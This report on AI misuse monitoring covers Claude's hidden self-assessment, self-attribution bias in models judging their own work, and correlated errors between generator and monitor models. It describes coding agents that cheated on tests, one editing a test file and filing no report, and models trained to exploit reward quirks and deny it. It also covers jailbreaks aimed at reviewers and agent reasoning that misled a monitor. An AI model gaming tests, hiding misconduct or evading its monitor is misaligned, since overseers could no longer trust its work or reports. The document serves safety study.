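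Model size probably explains some of the disagreement. BELLS included some of the strongest general models of its time, which had far more knowledge than the small filters they outperformed. When the general model is small too, special training can offset much of a filter's disadvantage in general ability. Kramár and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer disguised requests than their specially trained probe, which is a far less capable model.

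The largest companies can combine general-purpose models with specialized training. Anthropic built its latest exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, and OpenAI gives its reasoning monitor special training. A developer with a smaller budget may not be able to afford to run a strong general model on every answer, but a cheaper guard model may fail badly on content unlike its training data.

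## Claude assessing its own conversations

Checking every answer with a strong general-purpose model takes a lot of compute, partly because the second model has to read the whole conversation again. Anthropic avoids most of that compute by asking the generator, which has just read the conversation, to check it. An output monitor that uses the generator's own weights in this way is called a same-model monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which Anthropic has used since June.

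### What happens after each answer

Claude answers the user as usual. The system then adds a short hidden instruction to the conversation, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation." Claude replies with a compact assessment that covers five points:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it, as a score
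- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence

Claude's self-assessment covers the request as well as the answer, so it records attempted misuse even when Claude refuses. It therefore does some of what an input filter does, even though it runs last.

The user sees neither the instruction nor the assessment, and the system leaves both out of later turns. *Fable 5.5测试曝光，Claude每次回答后，还会执行一条你看不到的指令* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that self-assessment runs on Fable 5 and every Claude model released since. It doesn't run for customers whose contracts bar Anthropic from keeping their data. Anthropic can write exceptions into the instruction. For example, if a security team has permission to look for flaws in one program, Claude can allow that work and still flag attacks on anything else.

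### Reusing the generator's computation

When a language model reads a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The model uses them to look up relevant earlier text as it processes later tokens. It stores them in a key-value (KV) cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. By the time Claude finishes an answer, the cache covers nearly the whole conversation.

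A different model can't use this cache, because its weights would produce different keys and values. If a conversation is 10,000 tokens long, a separate monitor has to process all 10,000 as well as its own rules. To assess the same conversation itself, Claude processes only the new instruction, which is under 20 tokens, and typically writes about 10 tokens in reply. An assessment with an explanation is longer, but most conversations don't need an explanation.

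凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to computation on real traffic. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers, which start with a probe, add only about 1%, so self-assessment isn't the monitor that needs the least computation. But it covers any kind of misuse that Claude can recognize, while the weapons classifiers cover only a few subjects.

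The low cost depends on keeping the instruction short, so Claude has to learn the policy in advance, whereas a separate classifier can read pages of it with every conversation. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic taught Claude the policy in two stages. First, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full rules and wrote example assessments, and Anthropic fine-tuned Claude to reproduce them. Anthropic calculated the training error only on the assessments, so Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful conversations that came before them. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for using the right format, flagging the right conversations, choosing the right category and subcategory, reporting refusals correctly, and giving a priority score close to Mythos Preview's.

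### What the 78% figure measures

Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was also a language model with written instructions, so the 78% measures agreement with another model, and the true recall could be higher or lower.

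Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment catches 78% of the 800, or 624. Its true recall is then between 62%, if it catches none of the other 200, and 82%, if it catches all of them. The test counts any of those 200 that it catches as false positives. Harmful conversations that both models miss count as harmless and can't be identified from the results.

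The two models probably miss some of the same things, because Claude learned to assess conversations from a stronger model's examples. According to 凤凰网, one limit of this method is that the student won't recognize a kind of harm if the teacher doesn't. If the teacher and the classifier in the test were the same model, the 78% would partly measure how well Claude had copied its teacher.

Claude still learned more than a list of forbidden topics. When Anthropic removed every example of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing topic hardly fell. For fraud, it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. Anthropic also compared four models of different sizes at the same 1% false-positive rate, and recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures probably come from different test sets.

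### Misuse that other tools had missed

Some of the best evidence for self-assessment comes from investigations of its flags. 凤凰网 reports that one investigation uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, all from one customer of Anthropic's developer service. Anthropic gave the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, the flags led investigators to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before stealing their money.

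The flags also revealed prompt injections, agents that took actions their users hadn't authorized, and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models. A probe trained on a fixed set of harms can easily miss a new one, whereas Claude can flag a conversation that fits no existing category. Anthropic groups such flags by similarity to look for new kinds of misuse. It also compares Claude's self-assessments with the results of its other classifiers to find conversations those classifiers missed.

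These discoveries don't depend on the stronger classifier's verdicts, so they show that self-assessment adds something to Anthropic's other tools, but they can't be used to measure how much misuse still goes unnoticed.

### Why Anthropic reviews the flags instead of blocking answers

A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for blocking, because one in every 100 harmless conversations would end in a refusal. Harmful conversations are also rare, so most of the flagged conversations would be harmless.

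Flags become much more informative when Anthropic adds them up by account. 凤凰网 reports that the system groups flags by organization each night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. Suppose every account has ten conversations a day and the team reviews accounts with three or more flags. If false flags occur at random, a harmless account would reach three on about one day in 9,000, while an account with ten harmful conversations would almost certainly reach three that day. If one account in 10,000 were abusive like this, nearly half the accounts under review would be abusive.

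In practice, false flags are concentrated in certain accounts. A crime novelist or a security researcher might trigger several every day, and a harmless company with 100,000 conversations a day would have about 1,000. The priority scores should help the team sort these cases. According to 凤凰网, a separate classifier can then read the conversations worth pursuing alongside the full policy, before people decide whether to ban or report the account.

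Other companies also have to sort through many false flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes AI monitors at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. At first, only 0.6% of the monitors' flags were correct. The company then began running each monitor several times and requiring a unanimous verdict, chose a suitable model for each monitor, and relaxed some of the rules. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the monitors still caught every case in a test set of the worst failures. A company can repeat checks like this when it reviews conversations later, but doing so before each reply would cause a delay that users would notice.

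Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks, but it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers learning from a blocked request that they should try different wording. Another possible explanation is that some jailbreaks led Claude both to answer and to assess the conversation as safe. Blocking would also mean holding back the whole answer until Claude had assessed it, which would rule out streaming.

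Because the flags are hidden, attackers can't use them to learn what Claude notices. Anthropic made a similar argument for Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development, which it soon abandoned. A wrong self-assessment does less harm because it leaves the answer unchanged. But users can't find out whether Claude has flagged them, or correct a misunderstanding before an investigator sees it. 凤凰网 reports that most of the online comments it saw were hostile, with users accusing Claude of appointing itself the moral police.

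### The case for using the same model

One advantage of a same-model monitor is cost. It also sees the whole conversation, including earlier turns that change the meaning of the latest one, and its understanding improves whenever the company releases a better generator. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which presents the BELLS benchmark, treats misuse detection as a general ability to tell harmful content from harmless content, even when someone has disguised the harm. If that is right, a small separate monitor will fall further behind as generators and their users' requests become more sophisticated.

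A model can flag a request that it has just agreed to, because answering a request and judging it are different tasks, and a model can do one well and the other badly. *Prefix Probing* (2025) reports that in about 5% of cases, a model recognized content as harmful when asked but still wrote a toxic answer. Asking the model for a judgment afterwards could catch these cases.

A monitor built from the same model may also have information about an answer that an outside monitor lacks. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward system, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of weights, trained them to review answers honestly, and switched them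 on only after the model had answered.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model, without extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The altered model, with extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The same, reusing the KV cache | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The original Llama model had no information about the invented quirks, so it could only detect that an answer looked odd. The altered model, with its extra weights, often named the exact quirk it had exploited. However, the difference between 46.1% and 96.6% probably overstates the value of sharing weights, because the original model had not been trained as a reviewer.

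Reusing the cache made the reviews less accurate. A second version that reused it caught 96.6% of the exploiting answers but wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones. Self-assessment may avoid this loss of accuracy because Anthropic trains Claude to assess conversations without switching weights partway through.

### The case against it

*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that a small separate monitor understands less but is isolated from whatever persuaded the generator to cooperate. A same-model monitor reads the persuasive text again with the same weights. After a successful jailbreak, self-assessment works only if the question about safety stops that text from persuading the model. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model can't get around by persuasion.

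Long conversations make this problem more serious. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) compared conversations of 11 and 101 turns and found that, under persistent pressure, safety fell to as low as 15% in the longer ones. This may be because the model's earlier concessions stay in the history and encourage it to make more. Claude would have the same concessions in its context when it assessed the conversation, although a long series of escalating requests might make the user's aim more obvious.

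The generating model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as can the user. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. Klain (2026), in *Confidently Incorrect*, reports that a monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

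A company can protect a separate monitor by hiding the generator's reasoning from it. This is much harder when the monitor reuses the generator's cache. Even if the system deleted the keys and values for the reasoning, those for the answer would remain, and the generator computed them while attending to the reasoning.

Dietz and colleagues found some support for both sides when they tested jailbreaks on smaller Qwen and Gemma models. None of the 30 attempts aimed only at the generator got past the reviewer. When an automated attacker targeted the reviewer too, it succeeded after an average of four attempts. A brief warning about jailbreaks in the review instruction protected Qwen through 50 attempts but did nothing for Gemma. A jailbreak written for the generator doesn't automatically work on the reviewer, but now that Anthropic has published its method, attackers know they also need to get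 past a reviewer.

Sharing weights could also make a monitor lenient toward its own answers, or blind to the generator's mistakes.

### Training a model to confess

Self-assessment is mostly used to find misuse by users, while OpenAI's confessions, which Joglekar and colleagues introduced in December 2025, are used to find misconduct by the model. As Dietz and colleagues describe the method, the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. During training, the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task.

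Suppose a coding model passes a test by copying the expected result into its program. If a single reward covered both the program and the confession, the model could lose the points it had gained by admitting the trick. With separate rewards, it keeps those points whatever it confesses and earns more for confessing truthfully. Dietz and colleagues report that confessions had a low false-negative rate, meaning that they seldom left out misbehavior. They also warn that this training could make the model's ordinary work worse, because it changes the weights used for that work. Their own method avoids this by using extra weights that are switched off while the model answers.

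Rewarding honesty directly may matter a great deal. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten training runs that continued from the same saved midpoint ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. But when they trained the model to use a harmless phrase according to an explicit rule, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

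Confessions and self-assessments both have explicit rewards, so they should be more stable than the admissions in this experiment. A company would still have to retest them after each round of training, because a model's honesty about failures could change while its scores on ordinary tasks stayed the same.

Models often have misconduct of their own to report. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated. In 454 of them, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. In 163, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. One agent edited the test file, reasoned that a human auditor should understand why, and submitted no report.

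A model that deceives people in its answer could also lie in its assessment, as 凤凰网 notes. Self-assessment has caught agents acting without permission, but those agents may not have been trying to hide it.

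## Experiments on whether models judge their own work leniently

When Claude assesses a conversation, it is judging an answer it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their own work more leniently. The researchers asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate the correctness or risk of various actions. In at least some tasks, all ten gave better ratings when the conversation presented the action as the model's own. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

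### Three places to put the same action

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each belonging to either the user or the assistant, which is the model itself. Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings in three ways:

- in a fresh context, where a new conversation starts with the action in the user's turn
- in the same turn, where the model takes the action and rates it in one reply
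- in a following turn, where the model takes the action and the user then asks for a rating

Anthropic's self-assessment and OpenAI's confessions both resemble the last arrangement.

Khullar and colleagues varied both who produced an action and whether it appeared in the user's or the assistant's turn. Researchers can make another model's work look like the rater's own by copying it into the assistant's turn, or make the rater's work look like someone else's by putting it in the user's turn.

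In the main task, models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how correct the patches were. Automatic tests then determined which patches worked. In a second coding task, the researchers planted comments, seemingly from the program's maintainers, that asked for something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. Other tasks involved phishing emails and leaks of confidential documents.

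### How much the ratings changed

GPT-5 was much worse at telling its working patches from its failing ones when it rated them in its own turn, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one.

| Where GPT-5 rated its own patches | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly | Estimated recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1% | 83% |
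| Following turn | 0.92 | 8% | 37% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11% | 28% |

The last column assumes that the ratings of working and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of scores out of 10. It still shows why a drop from 0.99 to 0.89 matters for a monitor that must raise few false flags.

GPT-5's ratings of failing patches rose more than its ratings of working ones, which lowered its AUROC. A developer can't restore the lost accuracy by requiring a higher score for approval. That would have corrected the leniency if GPT-5 had added a point to every rating, because its AUROC would not have changed.

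In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when they rated it as their own. Every patch in that task was insecure, so the result shows leniency, but it doesn't show whether the models also became worse at telling secure patches from insecure ones.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Extreme changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a smaller average effect. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

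Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of a patch, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why a label has less effect than position

Telling a model that it wrote something has little effect on how it rates the work. Khullar and colleagues left insecure patches in the user's turn and told the rater that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Each model's average ratings in the three conditions were usually within half a point of each other.

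*Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports a similar result for plans to defend computer networks. The researchers had four models score plans with swapped labels, so that a plan by ChatGPT carried Claude's name, for instance. Putting a model's own name on a plan changed the score that model gave it by an average of 0.0 points across 108 comparisons.

Anthropic has tested its own models for this kind of favoritism. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favoritism. A good result on this test is only mildly reassuring, because a model could ignore a label saying who wrote a transcript and still be lenient toward answers in its own turn.

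Labels seem to matter more when they concern the model's own identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers convinced one model that it was another. The model then favored its assigned identity over its real one, including when it evaluated job candidates and medical chatbots. However, a monitor that doesn't favor a named model in this way could still overlook a fault in its own answer.

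Position may matter because models process their own text differently when it appears in their own turn. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token while reading answers to the same 20 prompts. Each of five large chat models was least uncertain when reading its own answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was widest when the answers were in the assistant's turn. The version without chat training showed no such gap.

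So a chat model can react to its own text even if nobody identifies the author. G. and Lindsey also found that models use a different internal mechanism when asked directly whether they wrote a text. This fits the weak effect of labels, but the experiments did not measure leniency, so the connection is a guess.

### How tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. These tests can miss self-attribution bias even if they put the examples in the assistant's turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches this way, its AUROC was 0.99 whether it gave the rating in the same turn or the following one. A developer relying on that result would expect a self-monitor to be far more accurate than GPT-5 was on its own patches, and might choose a threshold that let many bad patches through.

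This comparison changes both which model does the rating and whether that model wrote the work, so it can't show by itself that true authorship matters. Better evidence comes from tests in which many of the models rated each other's patches. Ratings rose most when a model rated its own work in its own turn, and often rose little or not at all when another model had written the work in that turn.

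The bias sometimes appeared even when the model had not written the work. In one computer-use task, models rated actions from a prepared collection as less risky when the actions appeared in the assistant's turn. With prepared essays, however, the same change made the average rating more lenient for only three of ten models and harsher for the other seven.

In an online discussion after publication, Khullar and colleagues reported results for the remaining combination, in which a model rates its own work in a fresh context. Models rated their own patches about as strictly as they rated other models' patches. One reader noticed that almost all the raters seemed to score GPT-5's patches below those of GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model. If the ratings were that rough a measure of quality, they could also have failed to show mild favoritism.

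### Choosing between two answers

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own text over someone else's, whereas self-attribution bias concerns how a model's rating of the same action changes with where the action appears. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested three models for self-preference on summaries of news articles. All three favored their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human, and they could also tell human-written summaries apart from their own most easily. This suggested that models favor their own text because they recognize it.

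A model may choose its own text because that text is better. Later researchers therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse, often using questions with known answers. If a judge chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one, they counted this as bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still exaggerates self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds the question hard, so it may fail to recognize the right answer no matter who wrote the wrong one. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again. Then

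self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer.

Qwen2.5 72B judged answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It chose a wrong answer over a right one 62% of the time when the wrong answer was its own, and about 43% of the time when it was another model's. Only about 19 of the 62 percentage points were therefore related to its having written the answer.

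The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured, and only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. When they repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4's bias reversed. On one set of articles, GPT-4 was 18 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. That result is based on only 59 summaries, and GPT-5 judged which ones were inferior.

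Self-preference persisted, and it may be worse in stronger models. On MMLU, it rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. Asking judges to reason before choosing gave mixed results and made several Qwen models more biased.

The control matters for monitoring because it separates favoritism from failure to recognize harm. A monitor that passes a harmful answer from its own model may have missed the harm, in which case it would also pass the same answer from a different model, and hiding who wrote the answer would make no difference.

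### Errors that models correct only for other people

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a large effect of position in a simpler task. Tsui inserted the same error, such as a wrong sum, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. Models often corrected the error in the user's message but carried on as if nothing were wrong when it was in their own reply. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

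blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn) / (success rate with the error in the user's turn).

A model recovers from an error if it reaches the right final answer. If it recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn but only 20% in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20 / 0.80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning. Tsui tested Claude Sonnet 4 separately and found a blind spot of 41.4%.

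The models were usually able to correct these errors but didn't. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui also compared a model's internal activations when the same error was in the user's turn and in its own. Shifting the activations toward the pattern for the user's turn led two small models to correct more errors in their own replies.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. Ordinary collections of example answers almost never show the writer noticing a mistake and fixing it. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, and models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

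Tsui's result seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that reasoning didn't help, probably because the tasks differed. Tsui's models had to notice the error while continuing an answer, without being asked to check anything, and both "Wait" and a habit of reasoning encourage a model to reexamine earlier text. Khullar and colleagues asked directly for a rating, so their models were already examining the work and still judged it leniently.

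The 64.5% figure does not mean that a self-monitor would miss 64.5% of its own errors, because a self-monitor gets an explicit request to check and because the figure comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, so presenting a self-monitor's answers as the user's would probably fix only some of its mistakes.

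### Judging in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues point out that developers can avoid the bias fairly easily by copying the conversation into a new context and asking for the judgment there. The same model can still judge, so developers don't need a second, equally capable model.

The main drawback of moving the conversation into a new user turn is the extra computation. The move changes the context of every token, so the monitor can't reuse the generator's KV cache, even though the two have the same weights.

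A cascade with the self-monitor as its first stage would not solve this problem. Rechecking only the flagged conversations in a fresh context would remove false flags, but leniency mostly causes misses, and the missed conversations would never reach the second stage. A company could at least measure the problem by rechecking a random sample of the conversations the self-monitor had passed.

A fresh context also helps less if the monitor still sees the generator's reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) asked models whether answers were factually correct. Models accepted about as many of their own answers right after writing them as they did in a fresh context with the reasoning visible. Hiding the reasoning changed the results much more, which suggests that the reasoning misled the models more than staying in the original context did. Claude's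 reasoning misled a monitor in the same way in the cases Klain described.

Leaving the reasoning out of the new context also has a drawback, because the reasoning sometimes shows the model identifying its own action as wrong.

Another proposed remedy is to disguise who wrote a text by replacing some words with synonyms or by paraphrasing it. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the reading-comprehension task that earlier researchers had used to test this remedy. Two of the three models showed no self-preference even without the disguise, so the disguise could not have reduced it in those models.

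### From code review to moderation

Most of this evidence is about how models judge their own code or actions, but a misuse monitor also has to judge the user's request. The user wrote that request and it appears in the user's turn, so self-attribution bias should not directly make Claude lenient about it.

A model's judgment of its own answer may affect its judgment of the request. If Claude has just carried out a request, calling the request harmful implies that Claude made a mistake. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), researchers placed a yes or no in a model's earlier turn, and this shifted the model's answer to a different question. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models become more confident in an initial answer and tend to keep it despite evidence against it.

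If misuse monitoring works the same way, a model that complied with a request would tend to underrate the harm in it, and one that refused would tend to overrate it. The monitor would then miss harm in conversations where the user received help, and wrongly flag conversations where the model refused unnecessarily. These experiments did not test that prediction.

Two studies of harmful answers found no clear favoritism when the judge read the answer as an outside reader. In *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, three leading models graded answers from their own and other model families. The judges did not consistently report fewer failures in answers from their own family.

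*MHSafeEval* (2026) compared how GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labeled replies from AI counselors. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's replies and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's. This is weaker evidence, because an agreement rate doesn't show which judge is more lenient. For five of the eight counselor models, the judges also agreed about as often as expected by chance.

These results fit Khullar and colleagues' finding that models show little leniency in a fresh context. They don't cover a monitor that judges in its own turn, as Claude does when it assesses itself.

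Training could reduce the bias in that arrangement. Khullar and colleagues tested general-purpose models, while Anthropic rewarded Claude for flagging the right conversations. To check whether the training worked, a company would need to have each model judge conversations in which it wrote the answers, then compare those verdicts with the ones it gives in a fresh context. The newest models in Khullar and colleagues' study date from August 2025, and the tasks were short, so the bias could be stronger or weaker in current agents that work for hours.

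Self-attribution bias doesn't affect an input filter, because the filter judges text that someone else wrote, before the generator has answered. This holds even when the generator itself screens the first prompt. A similar bias could arise in a long conversation, where the generator's earlier answers are in the context. Having gone along with earlier requests could make the next one seem more acceptable. A classifier that reads only the new prompt avoids this, but it also misses earlier turns that might reveal what the user is trying to do.

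## Experiments on whether two models make the same mistakes

A company can avoid self-attribution bias by using a separate model as the monitor. But even an unrelated monitor could pass a harmful answer for the same reason the generator wrote it, for instance because neither model recognizes a dangerous chemical. In a joint miss, the generator complies with a harmful request and the monitor doesn't flag the answer. The rate of joint misses depends on how often each model fails and on whether they fail on the same requests.

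### How often both models fail

Let p₁ be the share of harmful requests that the generator complies with. Let p₂ be the monitor's miss rate when researchers test it on one harmful answer to every request, including the requests that this generator would refuse. (Another model can write the missing answers.) The error correlation, r, is 0 if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, and positive if the monitor tends to fail on the requests that the generator complies with. The share of requests on which both fail is

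joint misses = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the two models failed independently, they would both miss with probability p₁p₂. The rest of the joint miss rate is the covariance of their failures, which equals the correlation r times the product of their standard deviations. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The joint miss rate can never exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂.

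The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula. The generator complies with 3% of harmful requests throughout.

| Monitor's miss rate in testing | Error correlation | Joint misses | Share of the generator's harmful answers that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.8% | 61% |
| 10% | 0.53, the maximum | 3% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.3% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.3% | 44% |

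A monitor that misses 10% of harmful answers in testing could therefore miss 61% of those its generator writes. The last two rows show that making the monitor more accurate can substitute for making its errors more independent of the generator's. If the miss rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.3, halving the miss rate helps about as much as lowering the correlation to 0.2.

A company could avoid estimating r by testing the monitor only on harmful answers that its own generator wrote. Multiplying the monitor's miss rate on those answers by p₁ gives the joint miss rate. But a well-trained generator writes few harmful answers to test with.

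### Capable models and related models err alike

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed on these questions 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

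Two models from the same company matched more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing an architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face, where architectures are public. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than a shared company. The researchers' estimates imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match 13.5 points more often than two average models.

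A company's name can also be a poor guide to a model's origins. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using one to monitor the other might have given a developer very little independence.

These matching rates show that models share specific misconceptions and don't just find the same questions hard. But the rates can't be used as r in the formula. A monitor's verdict has only two options, so any two monitors that are wrong about the same answer must give the same verdict.

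Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in another way. Their measure, CAPA, works like Cohen's kappa but sets chance agreement at the level expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time, for example, would both be right on 81% of questions by chance. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are nearly undecided count as similar even if their top choices differ.

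The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that strong models don't make similar mistakes only because the hardest questions are the ones they still get wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A judgment counted as an error if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes:

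effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect this to happen less than once. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Adding more models wouldn't help much, because at a correlation of 0.391, an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391).

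Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since Kohli deliberately included questions that divided people. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

### Pairing models from different families

Choosing a monitor from another company would have done little to reduce shared mistakes in Kohli's panel. Models from the same family had correlations only 0.047 higher than models from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. However, the panel is a weak test because it had only two same-family pairs.

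*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers gave true and false claims from five datasets to 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. This produced 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. For each claim, they recorded how likely the model was to answer "Yes" when asked if the claim was true, and they trained probes to classify the claim from the model's activations. They use the term "false agreement" for cases where two models accept the same false claim. This corresponds to a joint miss, with a false claim in place of a harmful answer.

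The experiments used two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe classifies a claim by whether its activations lie closer to the average for true claims or for false ones. A logistic probe learns the weights that best separate true claims from false ones. With mass-mean probes, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

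The rise comes from two families that contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than the rest and appeared only in cross-family pairs. Leaving them out gives a fairer comparison, which the formula divides into two parts.

| Probe | Pair | Expected by chance | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
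| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Choosing a model from a different family therefore gained about one percentage point at best. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would gain far more by measuring particular pairs than by looking at who made the models. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and shared errors on data that resembles real use.

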